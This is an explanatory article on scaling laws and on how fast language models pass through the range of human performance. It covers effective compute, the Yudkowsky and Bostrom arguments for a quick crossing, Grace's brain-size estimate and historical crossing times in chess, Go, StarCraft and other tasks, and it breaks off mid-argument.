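# How fast language models pass through the range of human performance

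## Scaling laws, human performance and how the two are compared

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the opening of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the tokens that actually come next receive higher probabilities. The prediction error falls along smooth curves as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computation used for training. A formula fitted to such a curve is a scaling law.

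The human range on a task is the span from weak human performance to the best. Writers disagree about whether "weak" includes people with no training in the task, and the choice can change the width of the range considerably. Scaling laws alone are not enough to work out how long models need to cross this range, because they describe prediction error rather than performance on tasks.

By 2026, models had reached the top of the human range on some tasks. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among the achievements of recent AI systems a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. It also lists the port of a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks.

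### Loss and the power law

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. If the model assigned probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69 and one tenth gives 2.3. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text that the model did not see in training.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of very different sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. The shape of the network turned out to matter little and its scale a great deal. For compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training uses, they fitted

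L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C the compute (divided well between model size and data) and C₀ a constant. This is a power law: multiplying the compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor, wherever one starts. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million times.

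If the formula held indefinitely, loss would approach zero, which is impossible for real text. Many sentences could continue in several reasonable ways, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend had to level off, and roughly guessed that it would do so at 1.7 nats per token.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the formula. From more than 400 training runs they fitted

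L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, the part that belongs to the text itself. (It sits very close to the earlier guess of 1.7, but the two teams used different text, so the agreement may be luck.) The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third the penalty for limited data. Together they make up the reducible loss.

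The two teams also disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and data. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the data, whereas Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both by a factor of about three. Hoffmann's team tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The floor accounts for 1.69 of each figure, leaving a reducible loss of 0.30 for Gopher and 0.25 for Chinchilla.

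With separate terms, when a developer divides compute in the best proportion, both penalties shrink with the same exponent, 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, and a hundred times roughly halves it, whereas halving the total loss in the worked example took a million times the compute. The two figures describe different quantities. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and reports that nearly every study that fits a pure power law to total loss finds about 0.05, while the 0.15 applies only to the loss above the floor. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan's team worked with smaller models and left some parameters out of its count.

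Even with the larger exponent, loss falls slowly. For a model like Chinchilla, another tenfold increase in compute would lower the reducible part of the loss from 0.25 to about 0.17 and the total from 1.94 to about 1.86, a fall of about 4%. The curve also may not continue unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions produce different slopes.

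Neither formula has a constant that marks the point where a model writes or reasons as well as a person. The floor of 1.69 describes how unpredictable text is. Researchers can place people on the curve by giving them the same prediction task. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports two experiments of this kind, in which people did worse than even GPT-2-large, a small model by the standards of the time. Models therefore passed human performance on loss long before they could do most of the work that people do. Further falls in loss may not bring steady gains on such work. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide abrupt changes in capability.

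### Effective compute

Developers use more compute each year, and they also get more out of each operation. Effective compute combines the two. Anson Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI newsletter, February 2026) defines it in the usual way, as training compute multiplied by the factor by which better algorithms and data have reduced the compute needed for a given level of capability. A developer with ten times the compute and methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. The old methods would have needed thirty times the original compute to do as well.

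The compute part is fairly well known. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), in its 5 November update, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Estimates of the efficiency part vary much more. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates 6, but its alternative calculations run from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and he acknowledges that the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

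To estimate the total, Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They get 11.25 and round it down to 10 times a year, which they call conservative. It probably is, because *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the total above 30 once it counts improvements made after the main training run, and Ho's best guess combined with fivefold compute growth would imply 50, or 1.7 tenfold steps a year. One tenfold step a year is a convenient round figure near the low end of these estimates. If Hoffmann's exponent still holds, it would cut the reducible loss by about 30% every year.

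Measuring efficiency gains with a single multiplier assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which isn't true of some methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to figures Ho quotes from the paper, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. So some of the progress that seems to come from new ideas may come from a few old ones that save more as training runs get larger. If compute stopped growing, measured efficiency gains might slow down too, and it would then be misleading to multiply the growth rates of compute and efficiency as though they were independent.

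### What "human level" means

The simplest way to compare a model with people is by percentile. A model at the 84th percentile does better than 84% of some group. Percentiles are easy to read, but the top performers all fall within the last fraction of a point. Counting standard deviations (SDs) above the average shows the differences between them more clearly. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, June 2025) shows how percentiles correspond to SDs in a profession of two million people, assuming that ability follows the bell-shaped normal distribution.

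| SDs above the median | Percentile | Rank among 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 84th | 300,000 |
| 2 | 98th | 50,000 |
| 3 | 99.9th | 2,700 |
| 4 | 99.997th | 63 |
| 5 | above the 99.9999th | just above the best |

The choice of scale affects how fast progress seems. Going from 1 standard deviation (SD) to 2 improves a person's rank sixfold, while going from 3 to 4 improves it more than fortyfold. A model that gains SDs at a constant rate will therefore improve its rank by larger factors as it nears the top. A model whose rank improves by a constant factor each year will seem to slow down when measured in SDs. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thinks SDs are the better scale overall but suspects that ranks may predict progress more accurately around the level of the best people.

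Games and programming contests often use Elo ratings, computed from wins and losses. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, roughly the chance of winning, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a lead of 200 points gives about 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1. Elo has no top. A program can go on gaining points after it has beaten every human player, which a percentile cannot record. But a rating means something only relative to the other players in the pool.

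The Elo formula plotted against d is a logistic curve, which looks like a flattened S. The same curve can describe exams, with a question of fixed difficulty in place of the opponent. A gain in ability changes the chance of success a lot in the middle of the curve but very little near either end. On the Elo scale, going from 50% to 90% takes about 380 points, and going from 90% to 99% takes another 420. A model whose ability improves at a steady pace will therefore appear to stall as its score approaches 100%. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at thousands of models on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). The best scores at each level of compute lay close to a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

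Most benchmarks come with a human baseline, the score that a specified group of people obtained on the same test. Whether a model counts as above human level can depend on which group is used. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which random guessing earns 25%. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" reported in 2020 that crowd workers, people hired online without special knowledge of the subjects, scored about 35%, and estimated that specialists would score about 90%. Chinchilla scored 67.5% in 2022 (Hoffmann et al.), well above the crowd workers' score but well below the estimate for specialists.

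A model that matches the median professional may still be 5 SDs below the best person in a field of two million. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, describing superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The size of an SD also depends on the group, since one SD among everybody who sits a university entrance exam is not the same distance as one SD among working mathematicians. Greenblatt admits that his estimates for Redwood Research mix the two kinds of SD. The baseline can shift even within a single trade. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* discusses software tasks timed on people new to the work, who need far longer than those who know it well.

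### Why the width of the range matters

Forecasters care about the width of the human range because it determines the time between AI that is useful and AI that outperforms everyone. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year. If going from a mediocre professional to the best in the world takes one tenfold increase, employers, governments and safety researchers have about a year to see what the systems do and adjust; if it takes five, they have about five years. These times hold only if the pace stays constant. Greenblatt's median guess, in the essay for Redwood Research, is that effective compute would go through about six tenfold increases in the first year after AI systems fully automate AI research. At that pace, even a range five tenfold increases wide would take only about ten months to cross.

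There are four main views on how wide the range of human performance is and how models will move through it. The first is that the range is narrow, because people differ little from one another on the scale along which machines improve, so models will cross it quickly. The second is that the range is wide, with the best performers so far above ordinary ones that models will need many steps to cross it. The third is that progress will slow once models have absorbed what people have written and done, since they learn largely from that. The fourth is that there is no single human level to cross, because a model can be far ahead of people on one task and behind them on another.

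## The view that the human range is narrow and will be crossed quickly

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gave this view its best-known form in *My Childhood Role Model*, a blog post from May 2008, ten years before the first GPT model. In it, he described a diagram he drew in lectures on the intelligence explosion, the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would soon become far more intelligent than people.

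Yudkowsky's diagram is a horizontal line along which intelligence increases from left to right. He wrote that most people imagine the line running from the "village idiot" to Einstein because those are the minds they meet. He instead placed a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end, with the two humans close together, and extended the line far to the right.

Yudkowsky put the two humans close together because their brains are built the same way, with a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Einstein may have had some minor genetic differences, which Yudkowsky called "engine tweaks", but a chimpanzee's brain differs from both by much more. He added that a chimpanzee couldn't tell which of the two was the genius.

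Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whom Yudkowsky had admired since childhood, saw the diagram in 2006 and said that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. He had grown up on science fiction about computers the size of planets, and next to those Einstein did not seem close to the upper limit of intelligence. He admitted that fiction is not evidence, but he had a better argument. Evolution shaped the human brain for hunting and for arguing over the meat, so multiplying two three-digit numbers takes a person's full concentration and trillions of synapse firings. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind working sixteen hours a day could in theory have 5,760 of them a month, but nobody comes near that number.

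The line has no units, which caused much of the later argument. Yudkowsky was measuring distance between brain designs, while Hofstadter may have been thinking of what each mind can achieve. On a scale of scientific achievement, the village idiot and the chimpanzee both score about zero, and Einstein scores far above everyone else. In the discussion after the post, Yudkowsky granted that his picture was less obvious on a scale of achievement. But he thought such scales were easy to rig, for example by counting how many times a mind has invented general relativity, and he wanted to measure whatever in a mind produces achievements. Two identical Einsteins would have very different records if one spent his life in an asylum.

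### Bostrom's version

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the picture to a much larger audience with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage (2015) notes that Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in placing the village idiot closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that a dumb and a clever person "have nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted in Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*).

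Bostrom also described the pace of AI progress, comparing it to a train that does not stop at Humanville Station. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes the talk. In Bostrom's account, researchers reach the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, the level of a chimpanzee after many more, and the level of the village idiot after many more again. "And a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", an eminent physicist.

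The book supports the timetable with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up if the effort grows or the difficulty falls, and Bostrom expected that both might happen around human level. Investors and researchers would rush into the field once AI seemed close to human level, and the AI would then start helping to improve itself. It could also improve quickly by reading the whole internet or running on more hardware. Observers might miss the earlier progress because the system would still seem stupid.

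Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, found this case weak. In her notes, *Superintelligence 6: Intelligence explosion kinetics* (2014), she asked why a developer would reach human level without having already used such easy gains as cheap hardware and the text of the internet. Language models support her doubt, since they were trained on a large part of the internet long before they could do a professional's work. She also checked whether extra money speeds progress, using renewable energy as a test case. Public funding rose steeply around 1980, and she saw surprisingly little effect on the measures of progress she looked up, though this is only one example. According to Brundage, Bostrom himself wrote that a slow rise could not be ruled out.

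An invented scale in Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) puts rats at 10, chimpanzees at 30, the village idiot at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200. A machine that gained points at a steady pace would rise slowly through the human range, taking nearly three times as long to get from the village idiot to Einstein as from the rat to the village idiot. On Yudkowsky's line, most of the distance comes before the village idiot, so a machine improving steadily would cross the human range in a small fraction of the time it took to reach it.

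### Similar brains, room above and speed

Accepting the diagram as a forecast means accepting three claims: that human brains are nearly alike, that intelligence far above the best of them is possible, and that AI will cross the human range quickly. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* distinguishes the idea that the range is small from the idea that developers will need little effort to cross it. The claim about speed does not follow from either of the other two.

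Human brains are alike, but sharing the same parts doesn't show that they perform similarly. A mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same argument would put it close to Einstein. Grace raised a more serious difficulty in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), using the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. An inventor whose first car is slower than all of them might conclude that small changes would make it very fast. But a slow rocket car may just have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix because somebody has already designed a fast car, while the inventor still has something like two centuries of engineering to do.

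Grace suggested that people may differ in the same way, and that much of the variation in intelligence could come from harmful mutations, which arise in every generation and which natural selection slowly removes. Mutation and selection together would produce a spread of ability however hard it was to design a better brain, so AI developers could not use that spread to judge how hard their own job is. A reader replied that computers might also quickly become better copies of one design. Grace answered that the best AI at any time is the best design anyone has, so there is no better design to restore it to.

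The chimpanzee's place on the line is also open to question. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that people outdo chimpanzees largely because they have symbolic language, learn from one another and cooperate. An educated person can learn the history of life on Earth and no chimpanzee can, but generations of other people worked that history out. If Vinding is right, the long distance between chimpanzee and human on the diagram reflects language and culture as much as brainpower, and it is a poor guide to the distance between one human and another. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) goes further and criticises ranking all minds on a single line.

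The claim that there is room above human ability is better supported. *Plenty of room above us* (2011) argues that the level of human ability is an accident of limits such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through the birth canal, neither of which applies to a computer. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, was less sure. He thought that AI research might one day hit a wall of growing complexity, perhaps the same one that people face, and noted that whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent. But his argument gives no reason to place that wall at the level of the best human.

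The human range could be a small part of what is possible and still take decades to cross. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Alexander contrasted what he called the common-sense force of Yudkowsky's argument with data Grace had collected. In those data, programs took decades to go from mediocre to world-class play at games such as chess.

### The argument from brain size

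Anatomy gives no figure for the width of the range. Brain size does, if one is willing to extrapolate. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, estimated how much cleverer a person with a brain twice the usual size would be:

1. Among people, brain size has an SD of about 10% of the average.
2. Growing by 10% seven times over roughly doubles the size, because 1.1 multiplied by itself seven times is 1.95. A doubling is therefore about 7 SDs of brain size.
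3. Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence. Someone 1 SD above the average in brain size is, on average, a third of an SD above it in intelligence.
4. Seven times a third is 2.3, which Grace gave as about 2 SDs of intelligence.

Grace then compared this with chess programs, which in her figures gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. For people she used 300 points per doubling of brain size, a number from a book on chess whose author, she noted, did not justify it. That number is about what one would expect if 2 standard deviations of intelligence brought 1 standard deviation of chess skill. A player who gains 300 points can expect to score 85% against a previously equal opponent, while a gain of 30 to 60 points raises the expected score to between 54% and 59%.

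If AI systems gained from size as brains appear to, the human range would be narrow. If the range spans 8 SDs, from 3 below the average to 5 above, a system that gained 2 SDs per doubling would cross it by becoming sixteen times larger. A developer who followed Hoffmann's advice and increased the training data in proportion would need 256 times the compute, or about two and a half tenfold steps. At Grace's 300 Elo points per doubling of brain size, those four doublings would add 1,200 points, while a chess program would need between 20 and 40 doublings of hardware to gain as many. The width of the range therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI systems gain from size as brains do or from hardware as chess programs do, and Grace left that question open.

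There are good reasons to distrust the figure for brains. A correlation among people does not show what enlarging a brain would do. Health, nutrition and harmful mutations can affect both a brain's size and how well it works, so part of the correlation may come from these shared causes. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the data. If brain size follows the bell curve, a person 7 SDs above the average would occur about once in 800 billion births, so nobody has observed what such a brain can do. In real people, a slightly larger brain also comes with blood supply, wiring and development that evolution has adjusted to its size. Grace called the correlations problematic but still suggestive.

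One could also argue that the estimate is too low. Brain size explains only about a ninth of the variation in intelligence between people (the square of a correlation of 1/3), so most of the difference between a genius and an ordinary person must come from other factors. If those factors are easy to change in a machine, AI systems could cross the human range without becoming much larger.

### Why people differ so much

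Scaling laws make this puzzling. Under a power law, a small change in size has little effect on performance. By Hoffmann's formula, doubling Chinchilla's size without changing its training data would reduce its loss from 1.94 to 1.92, or about 1%. Human brains vary in volume by less than a factor of two, and comparisons between species suggest that ability rises slowly with the number of neurons. If brains follow a similar law, people should be almost indistinguishable in ability.

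People differ widely in cognitive ability. Those three standard deviations above the average in intelligence make a large share of scientific discoveries, while those three below it struggle with simple reasoning. There are four proposed explanations for this gap, and they have different implications for AI.

One argument for this view is that a tiny difference in loss can make a large difference in skill. We observe only what people can do, not their prediction error. As a predictor approaches the lowest loss the text allows, the patterns left to learn are subtle, and hard reasoning may depend on them. People might be at a point on the curve where each small improvement makes many new tasks possible. Defenders of this idea say that the last few bits of loss contain nearly all the intelligence. If they are right, models should cross the human range very fast. A tenfold increase in compute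 lowers Chinchilla's loss by about 4%, several times what doubling its size would do, so even a fraction of a tenfold increase might take a model from the bottom of the range to the top.

A related suggestion is that ability follows a bell curve but produces skewed results. Someone slightly better at each of ten steps in a proof finishes far more proofs, so the best people can produce many times the average output even though they differ little in ability from everyone else.

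Another explanation is that the differences really are small, as Yudkowsky supposed, and only look large from close up. Psychologists build intelligence tests from questions that some people can answer and others can't, leaving out what almost anyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, and what no one can do. There is some evidence for this explanation from abilities that have a natural zero, such as running speed. When the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst of a thousand people on such abilities in 1935, the best were often only two or three times as good. But this explanation is incomplete, because some differences between people matter on any scale, such as whether they can invent new technology.

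In both remaining explanations, people differ in something other than size. The mutations that Grace proposed might make neurons noisier or the connections between them less reliable. Noise would damage long chains of reasoning, where one slip ruins the result, much more than quick perception. It would also slow people's reactions, because a noisy brain takes longer to identify reliably what it has seen, and people who score higher on intelligence tests do tend to react faster.

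On this account, no living person performs as well as a human-sized brain could, since everyone carries some harmful mutations. A machine with the computing power of a brain and none of the defects might start out above the cleverest people, so there would be hardly any range to cross. But mutations aren't what makes a weak AI weak, so its developers can't improve it the way that repairing mutations would improve a person.

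Or people's brains may differ in design, so that some learn more from the same number of neurons. One objection is that differences in large-scale structure should show up in brain scans and sort people into distinct types, whereas intelligence varies smoothly. The proposal is more plausible if the differences are in what machine-learning researchers call hyperparameters, the settings that control how a network learns, such as how strongly each new example changes it. Thousands of genes could each change such a setting slightly, which would make intelligence vary smoothly. Large language models are fairly robust to small changes in their settings, although brains may be less so.

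Genes might also act through motivation. A child who enjoys mathematics and thinks about it at dinner gets far more practice than one who doesn't, so the two train on different data. Motivation can't explain all of the difference in ability between people, since those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others that don't especially interest them.

Noise and settings seem to explain more of the puzzle than the other proposals, because they account for both the wide spread of human ability and its weak link with brain size. They also weaken the argument from people to machines, because if small adjustments separate Einstein from his neighbours, the implications for AI depend on whether developers have already found the equivalent adjustments.

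*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* (2024) argues that near the top of the human range, small changes in a mind bring large changes in what it can do, so an AI approaching that level might jump ahead without warning. Its example is Einstein, who in 1905 explained Brownian motion, introduced light quanta and published special relativity while working at a patent office, although his brain had not received three times as much training as those of other physics professors. Readers objected that evolution never selected people for abstract physics, so human brains may have had easy improvements left to find, whereas developers constantly tune their models for such work. They also objected that Einstein may only have been first. Someone slightly ahead of everyone else can make discoveries that others would have made a few years later, so his record is weak evidence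 that he was far ahead.

### An odd coincidence

A separate argument for this view doesn't depend on brains at all. Nothing in the scaling formulas marks the human level, so it would be strange if progress happened to stop there. Abram Demski put it this way in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that very capable AI is close. Demski compared the writing of successive models with stages of schooling:

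| Model | Released | Demski's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Elementary school |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate, in every subject |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate school, in every subject |

This progress took less than six years, and models that kept improving at that rate would soon pass the best people in every field. Demski admitted that the comparison is rough. GPT-4 did well on university entrance mathematics but still made mistakes in elementary arithmetic.

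The argument that progress is unlikely to stop within the human range is stronger the narrower that range is. Suppose progress is equally likely to stop at any of the next twenty tenfold increases in effective compute. If the human range is one increase wide, the chance of stopping inside it is 5%. If it is six wide, the chance is 30%, and stopping there would be no great coincidence. So the argument can't establish that the range is narrow, though it gives people who already think so a reason to expect models to surpass it. It also can't establish that models will cross the range quickly, because they could take twenty years to do so even if progress never stopped.

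Benson-Tilsen replied that a stop near human level would be no coincidence for models that learn from what people have written. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had first stated it. He still expected progress because developers had already found ways to train models on more than human writing. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have produced, and models can learn from those judgements. On problems where a program can check the answer, such as many in mathematics and coding, a model can try many lines of reasoning and learn from the ones that worked. Demski counted two such changes between late 2022 and late 2024 and saw no reason to think they would be the last.

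### Yudkowsky's revision in 2025

By mid-2025, language models had spent several years somewhere between the village idiot and Einstein. A user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of those years was that the diagram had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance and blamed this partly on "youthful idealism".

He still defended part of the position. He pointed out that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the question. He added that the crossing had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. Models had arguably not reached the level of the village idiot until GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

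Yudkowsky's reply started an argument about what he had originally claimed. Some readers thought he had conceded too much, because they understood the 2008 post to be about how much room there is above Einstein, and the progress of language models had no bearing on that. Others remembered a much stronger prediction, that AI would go from being almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within months at most. Yudkowsky agreed with these critics about what he was retracting. He confirmed that he had been wrong about how long it would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein, and said he hadn't thought anyone was disputing the space above Einstein.

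The post contains no estimate of time, which supports the more generous readers. But in his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted that capability would at some point rise fast, by which he meant over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. That prediction concerned an AI that improves itself. Between 2018 and 2025 people did most of the improving, so the slow passage of language models does not strictly refute his prediction, though it does refute the idea that the similarity of human brains is enough by itself to guarantee a quick crossing.

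Several of his defenders said that language models were the wrong test. One argument was that the models imitate people, so they quickly reach an ordinary human level and then run short of good examples to imitate. Another was that they make up for modest intelligence with enormous knowledge, which raises performance more slowly than intelligence would. Critics of both arguments pointed out that measured performance had kept rising steadily with each multiplication of compute, with no visible slowdown at the level of ordinary people.

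The best-supported part of Yudkowsky's 2008 argument is his claim that Einstein and his neighbour shared most of their design and differed by small adjustments, like tweaks to an engine. Leading and mediocre models from the same year also share most of their design, and differ in size, data and refinements of training. But thousands of engineers took several years to design those refinements.

Five years is far longer than the weeks Yudkowsky once had in mind, but far shorter than the four decades chess programs needed. It may also be too long for some subjects, such as mathematics. Yudkowsky put the bottom of the range in 2024, and in 2026 Genewein and colleagues listed a proof about the equations of fluid flow among AI's achievements. Measured between those two points, the crossing took about two years.

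## The view that the human range is wide and is crossed gradually

Most of the evidence that the human range is wide comes from games. In January 2015 Grace looked at how long programs had taken to pass through it. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go programs had improved at a similar pace, and backgammon programs took about two decades. Grace thought that machine translation and automatic driving were also moving gradually through the range of human skill. The clearest cases of machines crossing it in years rather than decades were in easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic.

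Grace expected general AI to behave in much the same way, taking some time to get from the least demanding paid work to AI research. Combining many skills in one system probably wouldn't speed this up. If each skill takes ten years to go from poor to excellent, and the skills start at different times over two decades, their average takes thirty years to do the same. She allowed that general AI might differ from board games, for instance if its progress came from better algorithms or more training data rather than faster hardware.

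### How long the crossings took

Grace and others at AI Impacts, which researches the history and likely course of AI, later dated several crossings. The table also includes limit poker (poker with fixed bet sizes), taken from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that followed the same method.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best person | 49 |
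| English draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, level with the best | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the best person | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, high professional | about 20 |
| Limit poker | 1997, above average | 2015, unbeatable | 18 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996, just below expert | 2016, expert or slightly better | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

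The chess dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The crossing starts with a program rated about 800 Elo, a beginner's level, according to a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for the number. It ends in 2006, when Rybka was rated 2902 and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't establish that a program is stronger overall. Ending the crossing in 1997 would shorten it to 40 years.

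Early dates for the other board games are no more certain. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could say only that programs were better than beginners by 1987, because the early ones rarely played in tournaments and had no ratings. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956. It ends with Chinook, which took the world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew from their match with pancreatic cancer after six games, all draws. Better records might move these dates by several years, but they would hardly shorten the time taken to cross the human range from three decades to one.

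StarCraft is a war game in which players command armies in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, cites private conversations with programmers for the claim that a program could beat a novice in 1998. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, one of the world's stronger professionals, by five games to none at the sequel, StarCraft II, so the start and end of this crossing come from different games. Scientific American reported complaints that the matches were unfair, and Korzekwa notes that AlphaStar compares less well with people when it is limited to human command speeds. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) reported that by October 2019 AlphaStar could defeat 99.8% of human players, which places it nearly 3 standard deviations above the median player but below the top of the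 range.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and in the usual test a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) sets the untrained human level at 81% correct (a 19% error rate), the median score of five people who tried the test. It sets the trained level at a 5.1% error rate, achieved by the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. The neural network AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3% in 2012, and a later network reached 4.5% in 2015. Baselines drawn from so few people can be interpreted in other ways. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats 5.1% as the average human error rate and dates superhuman performance to 2017, when a program's error rate was about half that.

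Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, compared programs with eye specialists, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. A program from 1996 caught 88% and cleared 84%, and a Google program from 2016 caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson puts the crossing at about ten years, although the two programs are twenty years apart. The programs started just below expert level, so they crossed only the top of the human range. The end date also depends on the test. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a trial of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 US veterans. The algorithms caught between 51% and 86% of cases, and most did no better than human graders.

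### The pace in chess

Between 1957 and 2006, the best chess rating held by a program rose by about 2,100 points, or about 43 a year. Grace gives a figure of 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware, so hardware alone could explain the rise if it had doubled every 8 to 17 months. The number of transistors on a chip doubled only about every two years. That makes 24 or 25 doublings in 49 years, enough to add 740 to 1,470 points, or about 35% to 70% of the total. Larger machines and better programs must have added the rest.

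*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes a larger share to hardware, leaving only 12% of the variation in chess performance to other causes, such as better algorithms. The two estimates may be compatible, because the paper counts all the computing power a program used, and programs like Deep Blue ran on hundreds of processors. But hardware and algorithms improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate statistically.

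Chess programs improved slowly on exponentially better hardware because they mostly examined possible sequences of moves, and the number of sequences multiplies with every move ahead. After one move by each side, a chess game can be in any of 400 positions and a Go game in any of about 130,000. To look ahead by one more move for each side, a program that examined every sequence would need its computing power to double nearly 9 times in chess and 17 times in Go. Real programs skip hopeless lines, which reduces the computation, but the amount needed still multiplies with each move ahead.

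### Why programs might spend so long among people

Alexander had once used Go to support Yudkowsky's view. In 1997 the best Go program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, but six months later DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Grace's longer record convinced Alexander that most crossings were slower than that, and in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* he tried to explain why.

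Alexander thought that Grace's suggestion, harmful mutations, did not explain the main puzzle. He saw no reason why a program that had advanced from the level of a mouse to that of an average person should need decades more to reach Einstein's.

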